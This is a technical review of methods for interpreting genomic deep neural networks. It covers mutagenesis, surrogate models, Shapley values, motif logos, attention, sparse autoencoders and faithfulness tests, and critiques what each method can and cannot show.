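Testing every combination of mutations for interactions takes too many mutants. A 200-base sequence has 179,100 double mutants (19,900 pairs of positions with nine double substitutions each) and more than 35 million triple mutants. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* attributes ISM's failure to identify higher-order interactions to this combinatorial explosion. Testing whole sites takes far fewer mutants, only three for two candidate sites. But the analyst must already have the candidates, and an ISM map may have left out the redundant ones, so it makes sense to also take candidates from a reference comparison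 such as DeepLIFT or integrated gradients.

In *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) proposed a shortcut called Deep Feature Interaction Maps, which mutates one feature and records how the attribution scores of the others change. Removing $s_1$ raises the removal score of $s_2$ from 0 to 1 in the OR network and lowers it from 1 to 0 in the AND network.

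### Inserting a motif into many backgrounds

Global importance analysis turns the insertion test into an average. The analyst draws $N$ background sequences, predicts each one with and without a pattern $\phi$ written in at position $i$, and averages the differences:

$$\hat I(\phi, i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(f(x_n^{\phi,i}) - f(x_n)\Big)$$

Averaging reduces the influence of whatever else is in a particular background. It gives an effect size for the pattern across a population of sequences, whereas an ISM map describes only one sequence.

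Koo and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts how strongly proteins bind short RNAs. For the protein RBFOX1, whose motif is UGCAUG, ISM had shown that one high-scoring RNA contained a perfect copy of the motif, but another scored highly even though its closest match had at least two mismatches. The second RNA contained several weak sites, which suggested that the effects of weak sites add up. To test this, they inserted one, two and then three copies of the motif into 1,000 synthetic RNAs of 41 bases, and did the same with a weak version, AGAAUG. The predictions rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies, with a smaller gain when two sites were too close together.

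The same approach revealed a network preference that may be unrelated to binding. ISM maps for many proteins gave high scores to Gs and Cs near one end of the RNA. Koo and colleagues placed a known motif in the middle and GCGCGC at either end, and found that the GC effect at the end highlighted in the maps was present for nearly all the experiments in the dataset. They don't know the cause, but say that many steps in the laboratory protocol could produce it. The insertion test therefore shows that the network uses the pattern, but not whether the proteins do.

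An average can also hide a pattern whose effect depends on its surroundings. RNA folds back on itself into hairpins, and predicted binding for the protein VTS1 was higher when the motif sat in a hairpin's loop than in its paired stem. Koo and colleagues could show this only because they designed backgrounds that fold into a hairpin. Similarly, a site from the AND network scores zero when inserted alone, although it is essential wherever its partner is present, so detecting its effect requires inserting both.

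### Fitting a simple model to the mutants

A surrogate model is a simple formula fitted to the predictions of a more complicated model. LIME, a general-purpose method, fits a linear formula to a network's predictions for many altered copies of one input and uses the coefficients as the explanation. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to DNA in a program called SQUID.

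SQUID usually makes 100,000 copies of a sequence, with a 10% chance of mutation at each base, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a model with three parts. The first gives every base an additive effect and sums them into a hidden score $\phi$, the second is a curve $g$ that converts $\phi$ into a prediction, and the third describes how the network's actual outputs scatter around that curve:

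$$\phi = \theta_0 + \sum_{l,b} \theta_{l,b}\, x_{l,b}, \qquad \hat y = g(\phi)$$

The values of $\theta$ form the attribution map.

These libraries contain the double knockouts that ISM never makes. At a 10% mutation rate, a seven-base site stays intact with probability $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. If any change destroys a site, about 27% of copies have lost both of two such sites. A linear model fitted on this library would give each site a score of about 0.52 for the OR network and about 0.48 for the AND network. These scores reveal redundant sites but barely differ between OR and AND, much like those from integrated gradients. Distinguishing the two networks requires adding a term for the pair of sites to the model.

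The curve $g$ matters because the predictions of real networks saturate. In one sequence with a site for the transcription factor AP-1, Seitz and colleagues found that almost any two or more mutations in the seven-base core reduced the prediction to near background. A third mutation therefore had little further effect, which a linear formula cannot express. For a representative sequence, the squared correlation between surrogate and network was 0.58 for a linear version of LIME and 0.86 for SQUID.

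They also fitted surrogates with pairwise terms to 50 genomic sequences containing two putative AP-1 sites. Damaging mutations within the same site had positive interactions, matching the AND pattern, because one was enough to stop binding and a second added nothing. Mutations in different sites had negative interactions on average, so losing both sites lowered the network's prediction by more than the sum of the two separate losses. The sites were therefore partly redundant in the network's predictions, as in the OR example.

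However, an interaction can be a side effect of the scale. In a sequence with three AP-1 sites, removing any one site lowered the prediction much of the way to its floor, so removing another could do little more. A pairwise surrogate without the curve showed positive interactions of similar size between every pair of sites, but with the curve added, some interactions were positive and others negative. Therefore, a +1 in the two-site formula is good evidence of an AND rule only if the output was not already near its floor.

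Seitz and colleagues' main benchmark measured how much the map of a motif varied across 50 genomic sequences containing it. SQUID's maps varied less than those of ISM, saliency maps and LIME. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the maps are faithful to the network, since a program that drew the same logo every time would have no variation. SQUID also predicted laboratory-measured mutation effects better than ISM did on the same networks. Because ISM uses the network's predictions directly, the improvement suggests that SQUID's surrogate model smooths away some of what the network computes. That may help a biologist, but it is a limitation for someone auditing the network, because the map describes a smoothed version of it.

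SQUID requires so much computation that Seitz and colleagues recommend it for close study of particular sequences, not for whole genomes. Pairwise models became difficult to fit beyond about 100 bases. Surrogates can also use units larger than single bases. *PoolParty* describes a surrogate for the splicing model SpliceAI. It is built from a library of sequences with extra splice sites of varying strength at varying distances from an existing one.

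### Shapley values without a fixed baseline

Mutated sequences can also supply the "absent" state that Shapley values need. Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2024), in *SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, keep a set $T$ of positions as they are and average the prediction over every possible way of filling in the rest:

$$v_T(x) = \frac{1}{4^{\,n-|T|}} \sum_{m\,:\,m_T = x_T} f(m)$$

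Here $n$ is the sequence length and $m$ runs over all the sequences that match $x$ at the positions in $T$. A base's Shapley value is the average change in $v$ when that base joins the kept set. This avoids choosing a single baseline sequence, though uniformly random DNA is still a choice of background.

These averages add to the computation Shapley values usually require. With 26 bases and none kept, a single average covers about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ sequences. For synthetic 200-base sequences, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) reports using about 800,000 rounds of random sampling on each input to get stable estimates.

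SHAP zero uses one set of network runs to explain many sequences. It first runs the network on a planned set of sequences and uses the outputs to estimate the largest coefficients of the network's Fourier transform, which rewrites $f$ as a weighted sum of patterns over one or more positions. Tsui and colleagues call this estimate a sketch of the model. SHAP zero then computes the Shapley values and interactions for any new sequence from the sketch, without running the network again. The number of runs needed for the sketch grows with $sn^2$, where $s$ is the number of coefficients kept, so the method relies on a fairly small number of coefficients capturing most of $f$.

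They tested SHAP zero on TIGER, which predicts how well guide RNAs for the CRISPR-Cas13d system work from 26-base inputs. KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, took 109 seconds per sequence. SHAP zero took 6.5 seconds per sequence when its initial computation was spread over 1,038 sequences, and its total time was lower than KernelSHAP's after 61 sequences. For interactions among up to three bases, SHAP zero took 6.5 seconds per sequence, compared with two hours for the existing method. On inDelphi, a model of DNA repair with 40-base inputs, the gain for single-base scores was much smaller. SHAP zero took 40 minutes per sequence and KernelSHAP took 55, partly because the initial computation was spread over only 134 sequences.

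SHAP zero's values correlated with KernelSHAP's at 0.83 and 0.84 on the two models, but KernelSHAP is itself an approximation. The sketch also predicted guide efficiency measured in the laboratory better than linear or pairwise formulas did, with a correlation of 0.58, but this doesn't directly show how closely the sketch follows TIGER. Both models take inputs far shorter than the thousands of bases that many regulatory models use, and it is unclear whether the shortcut would remain computationally practical at that length.

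Even exact Shapley values would not distinguish the two networks in the two-site example. If each site counts as one feature and "absent" means 0, both OR and AND give (0.5, 0.5). The interaction values differ between the two networks, so estimating interactions with little compute is probably more useful than the faster single-base scores.

### Clustering the maps of mutants

SEAM examines how the explanation changes under mutation, whereas ISM and the surrogates summarise how predictions change. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025) usually start with 100,000 mutants at a 10% mutation rate, as in SQUID. They compute an attribution map for each, generally with DeepSHAP, group similar maps into clusters and average the maps in each cluster. Finally, they look for the mutations that the sequences in a cluster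 share.

One way to interpret a cluster of mutated sequences is to calculate the entropy of the four bases at each position. At a 10% mutation rate, a position that doesn't matter has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. An entropy near zero means that nearly all the sequences in the cluster share the same base there, so that base is probably needed for the cluster's pattern. A run of positions with entropy well above 0.63 bits suggests that mutations have broken a site in the cluster's sequences.

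In the promoter of the gene PIK3R3, SEAM found a pair of mutations that no ISM map would have revealed, because either mutation alone barely changed the predicted activity or the attribution map. Together they created a new motif, the CAAT box, and the network predicted more transcription in the opposite direction. An initiator motif that had seemed inactive in the original sequence now received high scores. This gain of function follows an AND rule, and an analyst who tested only the sites already present would not have tried the pair.

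Some signals hardly changed from cluster to cluster. At one human promoter, this constant background followed GC content, and subtracting it made the motifs clearer. The backgrounds were similar across attribution methods and between networks trained on DNase-seq and ATAC-seq. The SEAM team infers that the backgrounds reflect biology. This is plausible, but both assays rely on cutting enzymes, so they could share technical biases.

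SEAM explains a network by clustering maps from other explanation methods. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the additive assumption of those maps and can overlook higher-order dependencies. If DeepSHAP misrepresents the network in the same way for thousands of mutants, clustering will reduce the noise in the maps but keep the error.

### Mutants the network was never trained for

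The main objection to all these methods is that a network may behave unpredictably on sequences unlike its training data. If scrambling a site lowers the prediction, the site may have mattered, or the scrambled sequence may just be too different from the training data. Nagai and colleagues warn that perturbation analyses depend on the model staying reliable on such sequences, which nobody can guarantee.

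One response is to use realistic backgrounds. Koo and colleagues repeated their main insertion tests with seven kinds of background, including dinucleotide shuffles, sequences drawn from the average base frequencies at each position, and real sequences with weak to strong binding. Their conclusions held for all seven. But the network was trained on RNAs designed to be diverse, so random sequences resembled its training data, and they say this may explain the agreement. For genomic data, they suggest using real sequences where the protein doesn't bind. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a study of plant transcription factors, does this, inserting each motif at five positions in 1,000 such sequences.

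Another problem, which also affects shuffled baselines, is that the bases replacing a site, or the background around an inserted one, may contain a motif by chance. A given six-base motif appears on one strand or the other in about 9% of random 200-base sequences. Koo and colleagues recommend replacing a site with many different random sequences and averaging the results, which reduces the effect of chance motifs. Averaging doesn't help if the network makes the same kind of mistake on all random DNA.

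The third reply is to keep the edits small. A single-base mutant of a 200-base sequence is 99.5% identical to the original and resembles the variation found between people. Small edits are safer, but they still produce sequences unlike the training data, because most networks are trained on a single reference genome with only one version of each region. Small edits also miss redundancy, because detecting that two sites can replace each other requires breaking both. A library with a 10% mutation rate changes about 20 bases in every 200. The network's predictions are therefore hardest to trust for the edits that reveal the most about how sites combine.

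Analysts can at least check whether a finding depends on the mutation rate. Seitz (2025), in *Decoding the Mechanistic Impact of Genetic Variation on Regulatory Sequences*, found that SEAM's background signals were stable across mutation rates from 1% to 40%. A signal that appeared only at the highest rates would be more suspect, as would one that differed between separately trained networks.

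## Motif pictures, attention maps and internal features

An attribution map explains one prediction for one sequence. To find out what a network has learned in general, a biologist would have to compare thousands of maps, so several methods show patterns instead. A pattern is easier to recognise than a row of scores, but a picture of a motif doesn't show how much the network uses it. Networks can detect a motif and then make little or no use of it.

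### How a filter becomes a logo

A first-layer filter in a convolutional network is a small table of weights, four rows high and often 19 columns wide. The network slides it along the one-hot sequence, adds up the weights of the letters underneath, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) sets the weights of such a filter by hand. It is eight bases wide, with a weight of 1 for the motif's letter at each position, 0 for the others, and a bias of −7:

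$$A_t = \max(0,\ \text{matching letters at position } t - 7)$$

This filter outputs 1 where all eight letters match and 0 everywhere else, but trained filters respond to many sequences to different degrees.

Koo and Eddy (2019) drew filters as sequence logos in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*. They ran each filter over every test sequence and dropped the sequences whose strongest response was below 70% of the filter's maximum. They then cut out the stretch around the strongest response in each remaining sequence, lined up the stretches and counted the letters at each position. The counts give a frequency matrix, which can be drawn as a logo like that of a real motif. The program Tomtom then searches a database such as JASPAR for similar motifs.

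Comparing trained filters with known motifs has become routine, but the comparison is sometimes circular. In *Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe*, which describes a software toolkit, Klie, Laub and colleagues (2023) initialized 78 filters as copies of known plant motifs, then compared the trained filters with the same 78 motifs. A match for one of these 78 filters mostly means that training left the motif in place, whereas a match for a filter that started from random weights means that training found the motif.

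### Why filters hold fragments

Many filters match no motif, even in accurate networks, because later layers can assemble a motif from pieces. For example, if one filter detects CAC and another detects GTG, a second layer can use the positions of their matches to distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC, so neither filter needs to learn the whole site. Once the network classifies its training sequences correctly this way, the gradients shrink and further training barely changes the filters.

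Max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each window, largely determines whether the second layer receives information about positions. Windows of 3 bases preserve the order of CAC and GTG, but windows of 20 mostly lose it, so the first layer has to learn whole motifs.

Koo and Eddy tested this on 25,000 synthetic sequences of 200 bases, each containing one to five motifs drawn from a pool for 12 transcription factors. They varied the first pooling window and adjusted the second to keep the rest of the network the same size. The table gives accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

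| First pooling window | AUROC | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

The network without pooling was as accurate as the one with pooling windows of 25, though almost none of its first-layer filters matched a planted motif. In its second layer, 85% of filters did. The first-layer logos were therefore a poor guide to what the whole network had learned.

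The last two columns show that a filter can match a database motif that isn't in the data. In the unpooled network, about a quarter of the filters matched something in JASPAR, but nearly all of those matches were to motifs that Koo and Eddy had never planted. With real data, nobody knows the true motifs, so the matches behind a reported 24% match rate may be coincidences. The number of filters devoted to a motif also doesn't reliably indicate how common it is. All 12 motifs were equally common, yet some got more filters than others, probably because random starting weights made them easier to find.

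### The exponential activation

Large pooling windows discard information. Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, found that a network can learn whole motifs without them if the ReLU in the first layer is replaced with an exponential and the other layers are left unchanged. With a ReLU, weak background responses pass through at modest size and later layers can cancel them. An exponential magnifies any background that gets through, making it harder for later layers to cancel. Training therefore favours filters that respond strongly to a complete motif and hardly at all to anything else.

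The experiment used 30,000 synthetic sequences built on the same plan, again with 12 TFs, and each network was trained from ten random starts. With exponential activation, 95% of first-layer filters in a network with four convolutional layers matched a planted motif, as did 94% in a two-layer network with small pooling windows. With most other activations, these two designs produced no significant matches to planted motifs. With softplus, 37% of the two-layer network's filters matched a motif in the JASPAR database, but database matches were again misleading because the vast majority of those motifs were irrelevant to the task.

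The result also held on ChIP-seq data for the same 12 TFs. In the deeper network, the share of filters matching a motif of one of those TFs rose from 1% with ReLU to 58% with the exponential. The real improvement is probably larger, because proteins often bind near each other and some of the remaining filters matched motifs of plausible partners such as GATA1. Accuracy was about the same with either activation.

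Koo and Ploenzke shifted and rescaled ReLU, sigmoid and tanh to resemble an exponential near zero, and these modified functions worked about as well as the exponential. A ReLU with a slope of 400 did not, so steep growth does not seem to explain the exponential's success. They suspect the benefit comes from a sharp bend away from the origin, which lets a filter suppress background.

Saliency maps also became cleaner, although accuracy alone did not predict which networks had clean maps. A clean filter is not necessarily important, because later layers determine how much weight its output gets.

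### Class-optimised sequences and the Deep Motif Dashboard

An older approach asks the trained network for its ideal input. The program holds the weights fixed and changes the input by gradient steps to maximise

$$S_+(X) - \lambda \lVert X \rVert_2^2$$

where $S_+$ is the predicted probability of binding and the second term keeps the numbers in $X$ small. Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Motif Dashboard*, made this one of three views of a network. (They print a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward large numbers unless $\lambda$ is negative.) The second view was a saliency map. The third, temporal output scores, applied only to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one letter at a time. It fed the network the first base, then the first two and so on, and recorded where the prediction switched from unbound to bound.

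Lanchantin and colleagues trained separate networks on ChIP-seq data for 108 TFs, of which 57 had a motif in JASPAR. They took the nine-base window with the highest total from each saliency map, and the nine bases with the largest jump from each run of temporal scores. They compared these with an older method that takes the stretch where a first-layer filter responds most strongly. The first three columns of results give the average number of matches to the TF's known motif among 500 bound sequences. The last column gives the number of the 57 TFs whose optimised sequence matched the known motif.

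| Network | Mean AUROC | Saliency map | Strongest filter response | Temporal scores | Class-optimised sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.902 | 243.9 | 173.4 | n/a | 19 |
| Recurrent | 0.876 | 138.6 | n/a | 53.5 | 11 |
| Combined | 0.925 | 168.1 | 74.2 | 113.2 | 13 |

The saliency map did best in each row that allows a comparison, but still matched the expected motif in fewer than half of the sequences. The most accurate network also had fewer matches than the plain convolutional one. Lanchantin and colleagues suggested that the combined network also used dependencies between motifs. They may be right, but the table can't distinguish this from a worse explanation, because a match to JASPAR shows only that an explanation is plausible, and nobody checked what the networks used.

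An optimised sequence is a matrix of arbitrary numbers, and *Predicting enhancers with deep convolutional neural networks* calls it "a little weird" to search a continuous space when the network was trained on zeros and ones. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* reports that the method gave randomly repeated patterns for mouse stem cells. A network that adds up evidence from each copy of a site would be expected to produce such repeats, but they make the output a poor picture of a natural regulatory region. At best, an optimised sequence shows what raises the prediction, and it does little to explain why any real sequence got its score.

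### Clustering the high-scoring segments

TF-MoDISco avoids the fragment problem by starting from attribution maps, which combine the effects of all the filters. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes version 0.5.6.5 of the program. The program requires a score for each base in the sequence and works better if it also has hypothetical scores, which estimate the score each other base would have had at the same position. For gradient × input, the hypothetical scores are the gradients.

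The program first adds up the scores in sliding windows and compares the totals with those from shuffled sequences, or with a fitted noise curve if the user supplies no shuffled sequences. It takes the strongest window, widens it on both sides to form a "seqlet", discards windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeats. If the network has several outputs, the program sorts the seqlets by which outputs they raise or lower. It then clusters similar seqlets and averages each cluster into a motif.

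Measuring similarity takes some care, because ordinary correlation gives too much weight to one tall letter. Shrikumar and colleagues compare

$$v_1 = (-1,-1,-2,4,-1,-1,-1)$$

with two others. The first, $v_2$, has the same 4 in the middle and zeros elsewhere. The second, $v_3$, agrees with $v_1$ everywhere except the middle, where it has a zero. The correlation of $v_1$ with $v_2$ is 0.98 and with $v_3$ only 0.87, although $v_3$ agrees with it at six positions and $v_2$ at one. TF-MoDISco therefore uses a continuous version of the Jaccard index:

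$$\frac{\sum_i \min(|a_i|,|b_i|)\,\mathrm{sign}(a_i b_i)}{\sum_i \max(|a_i|,|b_i|)}$$

This gives 4/11 (0.36) for $v_2$ and 7/11 (0.64) for $v_3$. Comparing every pair this way would be slow, so the program first roughly compares short patterns and then applies the formula to each seqlet's 500 nearest neighbours.

None of these steps queries the network, so any errors in the scores carry over to the motifs. Averaging removes errors that differ from sequence to sequence, but errors that recur remain and can produce a convincing logo. If a gradient method gives near-zero scores to a motif whenever the prediction saturates, that motif may be missing from the list. The default settings add a smaller risk. If fewer than 3% of windows pass the noise test, the program lowers the threshold until 3% do. Even maps of pure noise therefore yield seqlets, though these might not form a clear cluster.

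A clean motif can also accurately reflect what the network learned and still have nothing to do with TFs. When Pampari and colleagues ran TF-MoDISco on 30,000 accessible regions, the scores for profile shape gave several motifs that matched Tn5's preferences, whereas the scores for the total number of reads gave familiar TF motifs, including those of CTCF and GATA-TAL. Clustering helped to expose the fault here, since a recurring pattern is much easier to identify than scattered bases. The team later used TF-MoDISco to check a separate network meant to learn only the enzyme's bias, and found no known TF motifs in it.

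### What attention weights measure

Transformers contain attention layers, which let each position collect information from the others. Position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and every position $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The layer computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, so they look like shares of importance, and it is tempting to plot them over the sequence as an attention map.

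Attention weights measure only how much of each value vector goes into the output. Suppose position 1 has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and position 2 has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10. The output is 1, and all of it comes from position 2. Later layers may also not use the output, or may receive the same information by another route, since transformers normally add each layer's input back to its output.

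Attention maps are harder to interpret after the first layer, because the vector at each position also contains information from other positions. A high weight on position 50, for example, doesn't mean that base 50 matters. A transformer also has many heads (separate sets of attention weights) in every layer, and an analyst who picks the head that best highlights a known motif is choosing it because it looks plausible. Some positions may receive high attention more because of the architecture than the DNA. In language models, researchers have found "attention sinks", fixed positions that attract a lot of attention whatever the text. An attention map can suggest which bases matter, but testing this requires mutating them.

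### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit inside a transformer often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the activations of one layer as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

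The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Neither involves the genomic model's prediction, so the autoencoder is not trained to favour features that the model uses.

Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, applied the method to HyenaDNA-small-32k, a model trained on the human genome one base at a time. They trained an autoencoder on activations from its third layer, using 8,192 features, 32 times as many as the layer has units. To find out what the features represented, they labelled every base of chromosome 14 by whether it fell in a JASPAR binding site, and counted a feature as active when its activation exceeded 0.15.

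They scored each pairing of feature and label by precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's active bases that carry the label, and recall is the share of labelled bases where the feature is active. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a feature is active at 100 bases and 90 of them lie in sites for a TF, its precision is 0.9. If the chromosome has 9,000 bases in that TF's sites, the feature's recall is only 0.01 and its F1 is about 0.02.

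Some features tracked single DNA letters. Feature 357, for instance, was active at cytosines throughout a 500-base stretch. Other features matched the sites of a few TFs, including two zinc-finger proteins, with relatively high precision and varying recall. Guan and colleagues say their single-letter results agree with earlier work that found interpretable features in the much larger Evo 2.

This is fairly weak evidence about what the model does. The letter features are unsurprising, because the input already identifies each base and an untrained network might well preserve that information. Guan and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network. With 8,192 features and many motifs to try, some good matches could also arise by chance. A JASPAR site is a stretch of sequence that resembles a motif, so a matching feature may respond to the letters even if the model has learned nothing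 about binding.

A match also can't show that the model uses the feature. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* gives an example with a hand-built network. Each unit detects one eight-base motif without error, but each output sums only four units and gives the rest a weight of zero. A unit outside those four would have perfect precision and recall for its motif, but deleting it wouldn't change that output.

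### Switching internal parts off

The direct test is to switch a feature off and see whether the prediction changes. Guan and colleagues did not do this. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) did it for a different kind of internal part in 16 text models and six genomic models. They looked for "high-gain rows", which are rows of weights in a transformer's feed-forward layers whose outputs are far larger than those of their neighbours. In each model they chose one such row before seeing what its removal would do, set it to zero, and measured the change in the model's prediction loss.

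The chosen row did more damage than the median of five random rows from the same layer in 20 of the 22 models, and more than the median of the five rows with the largest weight-based magnitude in 19. An unusually large activation was therefore a useful hint for finding important rows, but a poor guide to how much a row mattered, since the effect on loss ranged from a 0.8% improvement to a 699% increase. The damage had almost no correlation (0.07) with how strongly a row's weights concentrated in a single direction.

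Even a large effect can be hard to interpret. In DNABERT-2, removing a particular pair of rows did more damage than the two separate removals combined, so testing rows one at a time would understate their role. In GENERator, nearly all the damage from removing the row came through its contribution at the beginning-of-sequence position, and restoring the contribution there rescued the model. The model seems mainly to have depended on a particular signal at the start of its input, but a researcher who saw only the rise in loss might have concluded that the row encoded something important about DNA.

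Tzanakakis and colleagues did not test sparse-autoencoder features, so we can't infer from their results how many of the HyenaDNA or Evo 2 features are idle. But the results make it hard to defend judging a part's importance by how striking it looks.

### Networks built to be readable

Another option is to design the network so that its parts have known roles. The simplest of these designs is *ExplaiNN*. Each of its units has one filter of 19 bases with an exponential activation, followed by two small layers that reduce the filter's responses to a single number $g_u(x)$. The final layer is linear:

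$$f(x) = b + \sum_u w_u\, g_u(x)$$

This guarantees an exact account of how much each unit adds to the output, with no baseline to choose and no gradient to saturate.

The drawback is that ExplaiNN's units cannot interact. If two binding sites affect separate units, a double-mutant test will always find zero interaction between them at the model's linear output, so the model cannot represent an AND rule there. A single filter could still cover two sites that lie close together. ExplaiNN's developers say that it does not compromise on performance. That may be true of the datasets they tried, but high accuracy without interactions would not show that the cell's rules are additive.

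Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, designed ARGMINN to allow interactions. Its first layer is a set of filters, and training adds a penalty when two filters respond to the same bases. Attention layers then combine the filters' outputs. Each takes its keys and values directly from the filters, so a high attention score corresponds to a specific position in the sequence rather than a mixture built up by earlier layers.

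On binding data for the protein REST, ARGMINN recovered the known arrangement of two half-sites, which lie either side by side or about 9 to 14 bases apart. Across several datasets, it generally missed fewer relevant motifs than ExplaiNN, an ordinary network's filters or TF-MoDISco, and it found fewer "extraneous" ones. Tseng and colleagues counted a motif as extraneous if it matched no known relevant motif, so on real data this measure would also penalise a method for discovering a new one.

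ARGMINN guarantees less interpretability than the words "Mechanistically Interpretable" in its full name may suggest. The overlap penalty is soft, so training can trade a higher penalty for better predictions, and two filters can still split a long motif between them. After each attention step, a small ordinary neural network processes the collected values, so a reader can see which motifs the model attended to but not how it turned them into a prediction. Tseng and colleagues argue that the design can represent any motifs and syntax, but this doesn't show that training will find them.

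*InfluenceNet* learns a readable profile for each pair of motifs, showing how strongly one affects binding at the other depending on the distance between them. Its developers trained it on high-resolution binding data for proteins that keep stem cells unspecialised, and report performance comparable to state-of-the-art models. The profile for the protein Nanog rose and fell every 10.5 bases, about one turn of the DNA helix, which fits what biologists already knew. Because each profile covers only two motifs, a rule that needed three particular motifs at once might not appear.

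How much such constraints reduce accuracy depends on the task and on how much capacity the designer adds back. In Koo and Eddy's tests on ChIP-seq data, networks with 30 filters had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.626 without first-layer pooling and 0.580 with pooling windows of 25, which force the filters to learn whole motifs. With 120 filters, the pooled network reached 0.637. They did not enlarge the unpooled network in the same way, so a gap might remain between networks of equal size. They also say that more filters matched relevant motifs as the network grew, but the percentages and error margins they give are identical to those for the synthetic data and are probably a copying mistake.

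None of these designs changes what the labels contain. Learning Tn5's sequence preference would still help an interpretable network predict raw ATAC-seq profiles. The network might represent this preference in a separate filter, which a biologist could recognize as Tn5 bias or mistake for the motif of an unknown TF.

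## Deleting and restoring the highlighted bases

If an attribution map is faithful, removing the bases with the highest scores should change the prediction more than removing other bases. In a deletion test, the analyst checks this by removing more and more of the top-scoring bases and running the network after each step. The test requires no known motifs or laboratory data, so it works for any map that ranks the bases. It measures only faithfulness, so an accurate map of the GC-counting network would pass.

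### Curves, areas and a random order

Suppose a network predicts that a sequence binds a protein with probability 0.9. An analyst masks the quarter of the bases with the highest scores, then the top half, and so on until every base is masked. The analyst then repeats the test, masking the bases in random order.

| Share of bases masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
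| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The usual summary is the normalised area under each curve. For $K$ equal steps and predictions $p_0, \dots, p_K$, it is

$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{p_{j-1}+p_j}{2}$$

The area under the first curve is 0.30, and the area under the second is 0.55. A smaller area means a faster fall, so the map beats the random order by 0.25, which is the number to report.

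The area of 0.30 means little by itself, because some networks' predictions drop sharply whichever bases are masked. Suppose a second network gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 when the highest-scoring bases are masked first, and 0.9, 0.35, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1 when bases are masked in random order. Its guided area is 0.25, which looks better than 0.30, but this is only 0.025 below its random-order area, so the map is hardly better than chance. A single random order can give an unusually high or low area, so it makes sense to average over many.

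An insertion test runs in the other direction. It starts from a fully masked sequence and restores the highest-scoring bases first, so a good map produces a fast rise and a high area. Two related measures use a single cut-off instead of a whole curve. If $T$ is the set of top-scoring bases, $x_{\setminus T}$ the sequence with those bases masked and $x_T$ the sequence with everything else masked, then

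$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_T)$$

A good map has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. In the first example, the top quarter has a comprehensiveness of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a random quarter. If the network outputs 0.7 when only the top quarter remains, the sufficiency is 0.2.

Deletion and insertion can give conflicting scores to a correct map. For example, a map that gives the two sites equal credit is correct for both the OR and AND networks from the discussion of mutagenesis. Deleting the sites one after the other gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 for OR and 1, 0, 0 for AND, so the areas are 0.75 and 0.25. Restoring them gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, with the same areas. The map therefore looks poor on deletion and good on insertion for the OR network, and the reverse is true for the AND network. Raw areas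 can help rank several maps of one network, but they are weak evidence that one network's maps are more faithful than another's.

Masking bases in random order can do more damage than masking the top-scoring bases of a correct map. Motifs are runs of neighbouring bases, so the top bases of a good map tend to come in clumps, whereas random bases are scattered. Suppose a 200-base sequence has five separate 10-base sites that all support the prediction, and one changed base is enough to ruin a site. Masking ten random bases will ruin about two sites on average, while the ten top-scoring bases may all lie in one site. A random block of ten neighbouring bases overlaps only about 0.5 sites on average, so it is a fairer control for a map with clumped scores.

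### What to put in place of a deleted base

Cutting bases out would shift everything after them, so analysts replace them instead. Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, compared three replacements: an "unknown" symbol (often written N), a random base and the complementary base.

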